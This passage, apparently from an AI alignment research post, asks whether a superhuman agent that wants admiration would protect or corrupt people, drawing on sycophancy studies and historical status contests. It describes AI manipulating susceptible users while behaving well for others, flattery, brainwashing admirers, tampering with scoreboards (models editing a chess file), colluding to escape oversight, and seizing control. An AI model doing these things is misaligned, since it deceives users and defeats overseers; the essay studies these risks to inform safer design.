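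Chen's offer of a free move to a richer group comes closest to testing whether agents want status for its own sake, and few agents took it. In the other studies, rank brought points, the prompt assigned it, or an owner might have wanted it. Those studies are good evidence that artificial agents can form hierarchies and react to signs of rank, but they can't show that any agent enjoys high rank or rule it out, particularly for a future agent whose programmers deliberately gave it a status drive.

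To find out whether a model's status-seeking comes from its setting or its training, researchers could give one model a hundred different personalities and histories, including some in which nobody cares about rank, and each time repeat the test of whether it will give something up for credit it can't use. If it made that trade only when its instructions or companions encouraged it, the motive would come from the setting, but if it did so everywhere, training would be the likelier source. Training that rewards users' approval would be an obvious candidate, since it can already teach models to flatter.

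## Whether an agent that wants admiration would protect or corrupt its admirers

A chatbot that flatters its users gets approval it hasn't earned, but the users can still withhold it. A superhuman agent that wanted admiration could flatter far better and do things to its admirers that no chatbot can. It might look after the people whose good opinion it wanted, or it might change them until they couldn't help admiring it. The arguments for each possibility are thought experiments, but research on human leaders and on flattering AI can test some of their assumptions.

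### Why it might protect them

The hopeful argument starts from the problem of Hegel's lord, who can't get admiration from the dead or by threats. An agent that wants prestige therefore has a reason to keep people alive and leave them free to criticise it. It also has a reason to educate them and tell them the truth, because praise from people who don't understand what they are praising is worth little. It also has to do something they will admire.

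Prestige seems to work as an exchange among humans. *The evolution of leader–follower reciprocity* proposes that followers give prestige to leaders in return for benefits. It cites experiments in which students and employees were free to choose which group members to give status to, and chose those who had shown they were willing and able to help the group. People may then compete to be the most generous. An agent that wanted prestige might cure diseases to earn it, as a rich man might endow a hospital.

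This argument assumes that the agent wants prestige exactly as psychologists define it. But training could leave it wanting something close to prestige that people don't have to give freely.

### Why it might turn them into fans

The pessimist in Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* expects that an artificial superintelligence that wanted human admiration would brainwash people into "adoring fans", then alter their brains so that they could feel far more adulation than any human can now.

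Much of the hopeful argument's prediction comes true in this story. The agent keeps people alive, doesn't threaten them, and gets their sincere admiration, but they can no longer decide whether it deserves any.

Human celebrities don't do this to their fans, but they also have no way to do it. Most people would probably also feel uneasy about giving a colleague a drug that made the colleague adore them, even if nobody could find out. If so, they want more than the colleague's feeling of adoration. This is only an intuition, and plenty of people have been happy to buy followers on social media. Whether an agent would share the unease depends on exactly what its reward function rewards.

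### Four things the agent might want

| What the agent wants | Cheapest way to get it | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of admiration, such as applause | Fake the signs | The agent no longer needs them |
| Admiration that someone really feels | Alter people's brains, or build minds that admire it | They become adoring fans, or lose their place to the new minds |
| Admiration from independent judges | Choose judges who already like it, and control what they hear | They keep their own minds, but critics lose their influence |
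| To be worthy of admiration | Meet the easiest standard of worth, or lower the standard | They do well only if the standard includes treating them well |

Programmers could easily produce, by accident, an agent that wants signs of admiration, because a camera or a rating button can detect only signs. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (Byrnes, 2025), someone secretly presses a reward button whenever he notices his robot following the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to learn a "desire to be noticed following the rules", not a desire to follow them. Similarly, an agent rewarded for each smiling face on camera would want smiling faces on camera. It could use photographs if the camera couldn't distinguish them from real faces, and tampering with the camera might be even easier.

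Felt admiration is harder to fake, so an agent that wanted it would need minds. It wouldn't necessarily need ours. If it could build software that felt admiration, and the software cost less to run than a human costs to feed, it might prefer to fill its data centres with fans. Programmers could specify that only humans count, but the agent would then have a reason to alter humans instead. (Nobody knows whether software can feel anything.)

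The argument that an agent would protect its admirers is strongest if the agent wants admiration from independent judges, because brainwashing them would destroy the independence it values. The agent could still cheat without brainwashing them. If 600 out of 1,000 people admire it, it could raise its measured approval from 60 to 100 per cent by consulting only those 600. Having someone else choose the judges at random could prevent this, but the agent might still decide which of its failures they heard about.

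A judge's independence is also hard to define when the agent is this capable. If the agent could predict how each sentence would affect a listener's opinion of it, even choosing between two truthful answers would mean choosing how much the listener admired it. Designers might count a judge's admiration only if the judge would still admire the agent after learning everything it had done. That would rule out many tricks, but someone would have to predict the judge's reaction, and the agent would be the best qualified to do so.

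An agent that wants to be worthy of admiration gains nothing from applause or brainwashing. But it needs a standard of worth, and it might meet that standard in a way nobody intended. Firefighters have occasionally started fires so that they could put them out. If the agent thought rescuing people was admirable, and its standard didn't mention where the danger came from, it could start epidemics in order to stop them. If its standard rewarded greatness without kindness, it might build cathedrals on farmland that people need for food. It could also revise the standard until it already met it, which would be easier than curing a disease.

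A human who wants to be admired probably wants all four of these targets to some degree, and a reward function modelled on human drives might produce a similar mixture. The easiest method would then depend on which target the agent wanted most.

### Letting today's judge decide

Byrnes thinks an AGI that wants people's immediate approval will flatter them, while one that wants their eventual approval will brainwash them. He thinks an AGI that only wanted to see itself as a helpful assistant would still flatter people, because most people don't think it is kind or helpful to keep pressing somebody who is wrong.

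A possible solution is to let people as they are now judge what the agent plans to do to them. Byrnes discusses this in *Act-based approval-directed agents* (2026), starting from a comparison by the AI researcher Abram Demski. An agent that wants the highest possible score from its own scoring program has a reason to edit the program. But if it scores every plan with the current program, a plan to edit the program will usually score low, so the agent leaves the program alone.

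The same idea can apply to a human judge. Suppose the programmers chose a man named Hugh as the person whose approval the agent seeks. Hugh would rate honest work 6 out of 10, but would rate anything 10 after the agent had brainwashed him. An agent that wants a high rating from Hugh in the future would do best by brainwashing him. If the agent instead picks the plan that Hugh would rate highest today, it does the honest work, because he would give that a 6 and the brainwashing perhaps a 0.

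Byrnes thinks that pride already works like this in people. For example, Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex would love Hugh's praise, and he could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest. But when Alex considers the trick, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it, and this bothers him even though the real Hugh would never find out.

The judge whose approval Alex wants could also be Jesus or a cartoon character, whom no agent can manipulate. This is the best reply to the story about adoring fans, because some people seem to want this kind of approval, and brainwashing can't satisfy that desire.

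Demski raises two of the several difficulties. An agent would consider far too many plans to ask the real Hugh about each, so it would need a learned copy of him, which could be wrong. Hugh might also be unable to judge a plan that relied on physics he had never heard of.

A commenter on Byrnes's post adds that nothing corrects imagined approval when it departs from what is good. The commenter also couldn't think of anyone working in philosophy or long-term strategy who mainly wants the approval of fictional or historical figures. Byrnes replies that he isn't offering a plan for making AI safe, and that a few people who sometimes act this way are enough to show that a brain can do it. He thinks some people stick to their self-image even when they expect those they care about most to despise them for it. His reply answers the doubt that such a motive is possible, but not the worry about correction.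 Alex has friends who will tell him if his imagined Hugh has become strange, but an agent that ruled everybody might have no one to tell it.

A judge could also approve a long series of small changes one at a time. In Byrnes's *Notes*, the pessimist worries that an agent that respected social norms might gradually and unintentionally shift them towards whatever else it wanted. The optimist answers that a single far-sighted agent would notice the pattern and disapprove of it. But suppose each step replaces 1 per cent of what is left of Hugh's original outlook, and Hugh judges each step by the outlook he has at the time and approves it. After 69 steps, half of his original outlook has gone, and he has approved every step. To prevent this, the agent would have to ask today's Hugh about the whole series.

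### Leaders who want to be liked

Wanting admiration doesn't always make human leaders serve their followers. *To Lead or to Be Liked* (Case, Bae and Maner, 2018) found that leaders with a strong desire for prestige sometimes put their popularity ahead of their group's performance.

Kellogg Insight's *How to Be a Good Boss* (2016), an account of Maner's research, reports that prestige-oriented leaders went against their own view of what was best for the group when the decision was public and the best choice was unpopular. When their subordinates wouldn't know about the decision, the same leaders made the choice they thought best. They also tend to soften criticism that their staff need to hear.

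These leaders still had their judgement and their concern for the group, since both reappeared once nobody was watching. Many of the leaders in the Swiss money experiments, by contrast, used their anonymity to take more. The two groups may have differed because they faced different temptations, since an audience discourages both theft and unpopular decisions. Hiding an agent's actions from people might therefore make it less eager to please but more willing to cheat.

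When what is popular is also good for the group, the desire for prestige does no such harm. Insecure leaders who wanted dominance wasted their best worker, but in one of Maner's experiments, leaders who wanted prestige gave the verbal task to a subordinate with strong verbal skills. Maner thinks prestige is the better motive if one has to choose. But *By Reverence, Not Fear* notes that prestige is sometimes used to exploit and manipulate followers.

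When their relationships are at stake, leaders who want prestige watch closely for signs that people disapprove of them. *The precautious nature of prestige* (2021) reports this from two pilot studies and five experiments with 1,667 people. A superhuman agent with this vigilance could notice discontent early and correct its mistakes, or it could change the minds of the discontented before they told anyone else.

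### Flatterers around the powerful

Much of the corruption can come from the admirers themselves. Byrnes gives two reasons why powerful people are often surrounded by flatterers. Powerful people can choose their company, and they enjoy being around people who praise them. Their subordinates also want approval, especially from someone important, so even an independent-minded person may start saying what the boss wants to hear. Byrnes has noticed this in himself when talking to famous people he admires. Subordinates have a more practical motive too, since people without formal power often use compliments, favours and agreement to get what they need from those who have it.

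People would flatter a superhuman agent even if it never asked for praise. They would depend on it for nearly everything, which would give them more reason to flatter it than any courtier had to flatter a king. An agent that wanted only signs of admiration would therefore get them immediately and without effort. To get honest opinions, it would have to persuade people that honesty was safe, which is difficult for anyone who could ruin their lives.

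A superhuman agent might be able to tell sincere compliments from false ones, which a king can't always do, but this wouldn't necessarily make people more honest. If the agent rewarded only admiration that it could see was sincere, people who talked themselves into admiring it would do better than people who pretended. After a few generations, it might have a population of sincere admirers without having directly altered anyone's brain.

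### Language models that learned to please

Engineers have already trained AI on human approval, often by collecting people's ratings of its answers and rewarding the highly rated ones. The results show what behavior training produces when the reward depends on signs of approval, but not that a language model wants to be admired.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everybody else. At that rate, an inspector who read conversations with 20 randomly chosen users would have about a two-in-three chance of missing all the susceptible ones.

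The simulated users were other language models, so we can't infer from the experiment how easily real people would give in. But it casts doubt on part of the hopeful argument. An agent that wants admiration may need to impress good judges honestly while it manipulates bad ones, so its good behaviour towards good judges is poor evidence of how it treats the others.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later explained that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the influence of the signal that had been limiting flattery. OpenAI could withdraw the update because the model had no way to prevent the withdrawal.

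### What flattery does to people's judgement

Several newer experiments have measured how talking to a sycophantic AI, one that agrees with its users, affects people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven leading models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. In one experiment, detailed in the 2025 draft, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with an AI. Those whose AI took their side ended up about one point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the AI's answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

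The effects can also build up over time. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,364 people either used no AI or discussed personal matters with one of three kinds of AI every other day for three weeks. People with a neutral AI felt better understood by other people than by their AI, by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale. Among people with a flattering AI, the gap was 0.13. People with the flattering AI were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70), though they spent no less time with other people.

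An agent that wanted to be admired more than anyone else could gain an advantage just by being easier to talk to than people's friends, without attacking its rivals.

John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann's results are more reassuring. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), they gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to an AI before deciding. The AI gave 63 per cent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they would have without AI. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82 per cent expected the AI to push people further apart.

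These findings conflict less than they seem. Cheng's team compared a flattering AI with one that didn't flatter, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering AI with no AI. Biased advice can be worse than honest advice and still better than none, because it contains some information. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their AI more flattering, it brought people together less, but they still ended up no further apart than without AI. The subject probably matters too, since people may be more open to correction about an investment than about a family quarrel.

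People don't seem to want unlimited flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more flattering version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave nearly 400 people one of four versions of a model for a discussion or for feedback on their writing. The most flattering versions were no more popular than the ordinary one, but people found a version that put accuracy first less respectful and less satisfying than the others. When a user kept pushing for a wrong answer in a separate test, the accuracy-first version was right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the ordinary model and 9 per cent for the most flattering one.

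The models in both experiments already flattered people without being told to, which may be why adding more flattery didn't help. A relationship experiment by Braiden Hall and William Hart also fits this explanation. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) reports that its 438 participants liked an agreeable chatbot more but felt they learned more from one that challenged them. It also reports that an ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the agreeable one.

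If people dislike obvious flattery, a superhuman agent that wanted their admiration would give them a lot of real help and exactly as much flattery as they enjoyed. People would find this more pleasant than brainwashing and harder to object to.

Admirers might not be protected by knowing that the agent flatters them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed real conflicts with an AI. A label warning that the AI might agree with them even when they were wrong made them trust it less, but didn't reliably reduce its effect on how right they thought they were. Conlon and Schwardmann suspect that their participants did allow for the AI's bias, because they were used to it. People can only do that while they have a rough idea of how biased the advice is. A superhuman agent could work out how much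 flattery each person allowed for, and use slightly more than that.

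## Confining status competition to limited contests

If an agent wants admiration, its designers might try to confine that desire to contests in which little else is at stake. Societies have tried this with ambitious people for thousands of years. Their record is fairly good evidence of how such arrangements fail, but weaker evidence of how often they work. Historians remember the famous ones, and every contestant could lose, whereas a superhuman agent might not.

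### Athens and the ten-year exile

Before Athens was a democracy, its noble families fought over the city, and the winners drove out the losers. In 507 BC, Cleisthenes fled a Spartan invasion along with 700 families. He returned after ordinary Athenians besieged the Spartans, and he probably wrote the law of ostracism. Tridimas (2016), in *Conflict, democracy and voter choice*, describes how it worked:

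1. Each winter, the assembly voted on whether to hold an ostracism. Nobody proposed a name or made a speech.
2. If the majority said yes, each citizen later handed in a piece of broken pottery with one man's name on it.
3. If at least 6,000 people voted, the man with the most votes had ten days to leave Athens for ten years. He kept his property.

The leadership of the city was at stake in an ostracism, and the citizens enforced the result. An exile could still be rich, but he couldn't use his money or friends to gain influence at home. Only ten cases are reasonably certain, all between 487 and 416 BC. Forsdyke (2009), in *Exile, Ostracism, and Democracy*, considers ostracism mainly symbolic, a reminder to aristocrats that the people now decided who went into exile.

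Ostracism failed when two rivals joined forces to get around it. According to Plutarch's *Life of Nicias*, Nicias, who wanted peace with Sparta, and Alcibiades, who wanted war, both risked exile. A third politician, Hyperbolus, was stirring people up against them. The two rivals secretly united their followers and got Hyperbolus exiled instead, and the Athenians never ostracised anyone again. Plutarch was writing centuries later, and Forsdyke doubts that politicians could have directed so many votes. The voters also had their own motives. Plutarch's *Life of Alcibiades* says that ostracism relieved their envy more than their fear.

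Why would a powerful man accept a rule that could exile him? Tridimas compares what he could expect from fighting and from politics. Let Y be his income and R the value of power to him. If he has a chance p of winning a fight that destroys a share d of everything and costs him a share g of his income, fighting is worth

p(1 − d)(Y + R) − gY.

In politics, he has a chance q of winning the vote and a chance f of escaping ostracism. Campaigning costs a share x of his income, and exile would cost a share w. Politics is then worth

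fqR + [1 − w(1 − f) − x]Y.

If Y and R are both 100, q is 0.5, f is 0.9, w is 0.2 and x is 0.1, politics is worth 133 to him, whatever his chances of winning a fight.

| Leader | Chance of winning a fight | Share destroyed | Cost of fighting | Value of fighting | Value of politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched | 50% | 30% | 10 | 60 | 133 |
| Certain to win, but with damage | 100% | 30% | 10 | 130 | 133 |
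| Certain to win, without damage | 100% | 0% | 0 | 200 | 133 |

In this example, even a man who is certain to win slightly prefers politics, because a civil war would ruin much of what he was fighting for. An agent that could take over without damage loses that reason too. If it were also certain to win every vote and gave up nothing to campaign, politics would be worth 200, the same as force. The exception is an agent that wants prestige, because it would value power more if people gave it freely, so R would be larger in politics than after a coup.

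### The Roman ladder of offices

Roman aristocrats competed in annual elections for a series of public offices. Pina Polo (2025), in *Cursus Honorum*, explains that the offices were unpaid, which kept out anyone who had to work for a living, and that former office-holders sat in the Senate in order of the highest office they had reached. A law of 180 BC is usually thought to have fixed the order of the offices and their minimum ages, although Hans Beck argues in the same book that the sequence was never so systematic. By the first century BC, voters chose twenty junior magistrates called quaestors each year but only two consuls, so at most one quaestor in ten could become consul.

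Voters decided who rose, and the Senate and fellow magistrates restrained those who did. A consul had great power, but he couldn't turn it into permanent rule because he held office for only a year and shared it with a colleague who could block him. Losing was also bearable for a long time. In the early second century BC, many defeated candidates ran again, and some won only after two or three more attempts. After Sulla's dictatorship, which ended around 80 BC, many gave up after a single defeat. Martin Jehne, another contributor, asks whether the cost of campaigning was the reason.

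Rome's ladder of offices collapsed because one of its prizes was command of an army. During long foreign wars, soldiers came to rely on their commanders, rather than the Senate, for land and money. Sulla marched on Rome in 88 BC after the assembly gave his command to a rival. As dictator he tightened the rules for holding office, but in 70 BC Pompey became consul at 35 without having held the lower offices, because he had an army and popular support. In 49 BC, Julius Caesar, who wrote that his standing had always mattered more to him than his life, invaded Italy rather than give up his command on his opponents' terms.

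Even while Rome's ladder of political offices worked, it protected Romans much better than anyone else. Victories abroad helped a man's career, so ambitious Romans had a reason to start wars. If several AIs competed under rules that only stopped them from harming one another, people could end up in the position of the Gauls, whom Caesar conquered on his way to power.

### Competitive feasts

The Kwakiutl of Canada's Pacific coast competed for status by giving things away. At a potlatch, a host claimed a title, a crest or a seat of honour, and gave his guests blankets and other goods for witnessing the claim. In the fiercest contests, chiefs also burned fish oil or broke valuable sheets of copper, and a rival who couldn't match this lost face. A claim meant little if the guests didn't accept it. A successful host had given away the goods, and his new rank didn't let him command his rivals'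 followers. But he could expect gifts in return later, and some chiefs owned slaves, so the arrangement was far from egalitarian.

Helen Codere, in *Fighting with Property* (1950), argued that potlatches replaced war. The number of blankets given away at a potlatch grew from hundreds to tens of thousands as fighting between villages died out in the nineteenth century. This fits the idea that potlatches were an outlet for aggression, but British gunboats were also shelling villages at the time, which gave people another reason to stop fighting. Trade and wages also left hosts with more to give away, and epidemics killed so many title-holders that more people could compete for the vacant seats. We can't tell from this history how much the feasts reduced fighting.

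The potlatch's weakness as a contest was escalation, since each gift meant the next had to be larger. But a Canadian ban, in force from 1885 to 1951, is what stopped potlatches or drove them underground. Kwakiutl communities hold them again today.

An agent that owned every factory could give more than anyone else while sacrificing almost nothing. Its gifts might still be useful, but they would no longer show that it had given up anything, and nobody could give as much in return.

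### Priority and prizes in science

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1957 that scientists compete above all for recognition as the first to discover something. To get that recognition they have to publish, which makes the discovery available to everyone else. Editors, prize committees and other scientists decide who deserves credit. A prize-winner may get more money and students but can't order anyone to accept a theory.

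Scientists sometimes gain control of the body that judges their disputes. When Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz quarrelled over who had invented calculus, the Royal Society, of which Newton was president, appointed a committee to investigate. Newton secretly wrote much of its report, which found in his favour.

Reputation also affects judgements that are supposed to ignore it. Jürgen Huber and colleagues (2022) sent economists the same paper under different names. When the named author was a Nobel laureate, 23 per cent of reviewers recommended rejection, compared with 65 per cent when it was a little-known young researcher. Some scientists also cheat. Hwang Woo-suk became a national hero in South Korea for claiming to have cloned human embryos and obtained stem cells from them, but investigators found in 2005 and 2006 that he had made up his results. Other laboratories could expose him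 because they could check his work, but people might have no way to check a discovery that only a superhuman agent understood.

### Money and sport as outlets

Albert Hirschman's *The Passions and the Interests* (1977) traces the hope among seventeenth- and eighteenth-century writers that making money would tame more violent passions. They thought greed was at least steady and predictable, so it might keep the love of glory in check. Keynes later wrote that it was better for a man to "tyrannise over his bank balance" than over other people.

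Montesquieu noticed that merchants who could move their wealth abroad on paper were hard to rob, so kings had to treat them better. James Steuart compared a commercial economy to a delicate watch that breaks if a ruler handles it roughly. Hirschman described what these writers expected but didn't claim that events had proved them right. Both mechanisms would fail with an agent that controlled every place the money could go and could repair any damage it did to the economy.

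Besides business and sport, Fukuyama's outlets for the desire to be superior include science, democratic politics, dangerous hobbies such as mountaineering, and refined arts such as the tea ceremony. These outlets differ in how much power over other people they give the winner. Reaching a summit first gives a mountaineer none, whereas a successful politician or a billionaire gains a great deal.

The evidence that sport reduces aggression is poor. Richard Sipes (1973) compared ten warlike societies with ten peaceful ones and found combat sports in nine of the warlike societies but only two of the peaceful ones. If combat sports were a substitute for war, they should have been more common in the peaceful societies. Brad Bushman (2002) found that insulted students who hit a punching bag while thinking about the person who insulted them became more aggressive than students who did nothing.

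Sport can also affect people who aren't playing. In *Family Violence and Football* (2011), David Card and Gordon Dahl found that men's violence against their partners rose by about 10 per cent when the local American football team lost a game it was expected to win. Andrew Bertoli (2017) found that countries that narrowly qualified for the football World Cup became more aggressive towards other states than countries that narrowly missed out.

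A 2017 meta-analysis of a few small studies found that martial arts training made young people less aggressive, but lessons in self-control may explain this better than the fighting does. Sport gives people useful rules for competing, but designers shouldn't expect playing to rid an agent of its desire to win.

### What keeps a contest contained

Contests seem to stay limited when an umpire is stronger than the players. Athenian citizens and Kwakiutl guests filled this role, but nobody in Rome could stop Caesar. In *Politics*, Aristotle argues that a city could justly exile someone who had too much wealth or too many friends, although cities often misused this power for factional ends. But he thought no law could bind a man so superior in virtue and political ability that he was like "a God among men". He mentions a fable in which hares demand equality from lions, who in the usual version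 ask where the hares' claws and teeth are. He concludes that everyone should gladly obey such a man.

That conclusion depends on the man's virtue, and winning contests doesn't show that an agent is virtuous. Aristotle says the Argonauts left Heracles behind because he far surpassed the rest of the crew. People can exclude a superhuman agent only beforehand, by not building it or not giving it access to the world. Aristotle adds that a lawmaker would do better to arrange the state so that it never needs ostracism, and programmers would likewise do better to design an agent that never needs to be excluded.

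Limiting how far winners can turn rank into power also makes status contests safer. This works for athletes partly because running fast is little use in a courtroom or on a battlefield. But the planning and persuasion that would let a superhuman agent win a limited contest would also help it win any other. Designers could refuse to give the winner money, computing power or authority, but that wouldn't stop an agent that could take them itself.

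Having many separate status contests lets more people succeed because no one person can win them all, but a superhuman agent could. People might still keep some contests for themselves, as they do in chess, which remains popular although a computer beat the world champion in 1997. Unlike chess programs, though, an agent with a status drive might mind being excluded.

Regular resets, such as elections and new sporting seasons, stop early winners from staying on top. Death has the same effect. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2019) found that after an eminent life scientist died early, researchers who had never worked with the star published more in that scientist's field. An artificial agent wouldn't die, and if it valued its record, it would have a reason to prevent anyone from erasing that record. Even if it allowed yearly resets, a superhuman agent would win each new contest.

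All four conditions therefore depend on the agent's weakness or its cooperation.

### An arena whose results are all that counts

Programmers could reward an agent only for its results in one harmless contest, such as a chess league. The agent would then have no direct reason to care whether people deferred to it. The most likely failure is that it would tamper with the scoreboard. Early in 2025, Palisade Research told language models to beat a powerful chess program, and some tried to win by editing the file that recorded the position of the pieces.

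If the agent only changed a number, nobody would be much worse off. But somebody might change it back, so the agent would have the same reason as the chair-maker to disarm anyone who could interfere. Even an agent that competed honestly would want more computing power.

### A drive that satiates

An agent might be safer if each extra bit of admiration mattered less to it than the last. Suppose it values an amount a of admiration at 1 − e⁻ᵃ, so no amount is worth more than 1. If people willingly give it 5 units, the value to it is already 0.993. Taking over the world could add at most 0.007, so even a slight dislike of harming people, worth 0.01 on the same scale, would be enough to stop it.

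The weak point is that the agent may doubt the admiration will last. If it thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that people will stop admiring it, their offer is worth only 0.95 × 0.993, or about 0.943. A takeover that is certain to succeed is then worth about 0.057 more, which outweighs the agent's slight dislike of taking over. The most likely failure is an agent that wants only a modest amount of admiration but takes control to guarantee it.

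A similar dispute appears in the comments on Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. A reader recommends making AIs averse to risk, so that they prefer a small guaranteed payment to a gamble on taking over. Byrnes replies that offers are worth nothing to an AI that can take what it wants without risk. The reader suggests letting the AI control the account that pays it, so that people can't break their promise. That would solve the problem in the example above if the agent wanted money, but admiration that people give freely can't be held in an account.

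### Many agents that check one another

Several ambitious agents could keep one another from ruling, as the American founders hoped ambitious politicians would. Each may be able to beat all of humanity and still lose to the others combined.

However, one agent could pull ahead. Suppose five agents start equally strong. One doubles its strength every month, and the others double theirs every two months. After four months, the first is 16 times as strong as it was and each of the others is 4 times as strong, so the first is as strong as the other four combined.

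Collusion seems even more likely, particularly among copies that can predict one another. Nicias and Alcibiades colluded while they were bitter rivals. Byrnes discusses a related scheme where AIs argue opposing sides of a question before a judge, which may be another AI. He objects that they might all prefer to subvert the debate and escape. His *Notes* also consider agents that are eager to please people and don't want to escape, but these might not care enough about winning to expose each other's mistakes. A designer would need agents that are competitive enough to check their rivals but unwilling to collude with them.

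### Leaving the competitive drive out

The remaining option is to give the agent no desire to beat anyone. Byrnes would remove some of that desire by leaving out the rewards for provoking enemies and enjoying their suffering. In his theory, the brain marks each person as more of a friend or more of an enemy, and the mark determines whether that person's pleasure feels good or bad. A programmer could fix the mark so that everyone always counts as a friend. Byrnes isn't worried that such an agent would be too gentle to fight bullies, because sympathy for the victims would give it a reason to stop them.

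He is less sure that removing spite would leave empathy intact. He thinks people understand others' feelings partly by briefly feeling a version of them, so an agent that lacked a major human emotion might simulate other people badly. It might need a trace of spite, perhaps only during training, or programmers might compensate in some other way. One reader expects friendly and hostile motives to develop together and become harder to separate as a system grows more capable. Nobody has tested either idea. Researchers could train two otherwise identical agents, one without spite and one with a little, and compare how well they predict what angry or humiliated people will do.

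Byrnes's version would still want approval, so it could still compete for admiration. A stricter design would leave out the desire for approval too, but might lose the pride and respect for norms that he hopes it will produce. Either agent might learn to compete because winning helped with some other goal, which seems the most likely failure. Even so, leaving status drives out looks like a better starting point than an arena or a balance of rivals, because it doesn't require anyone to keep a powerful competitor inside the rules. An ambitious owner might still tell the agent to win on his behalf.
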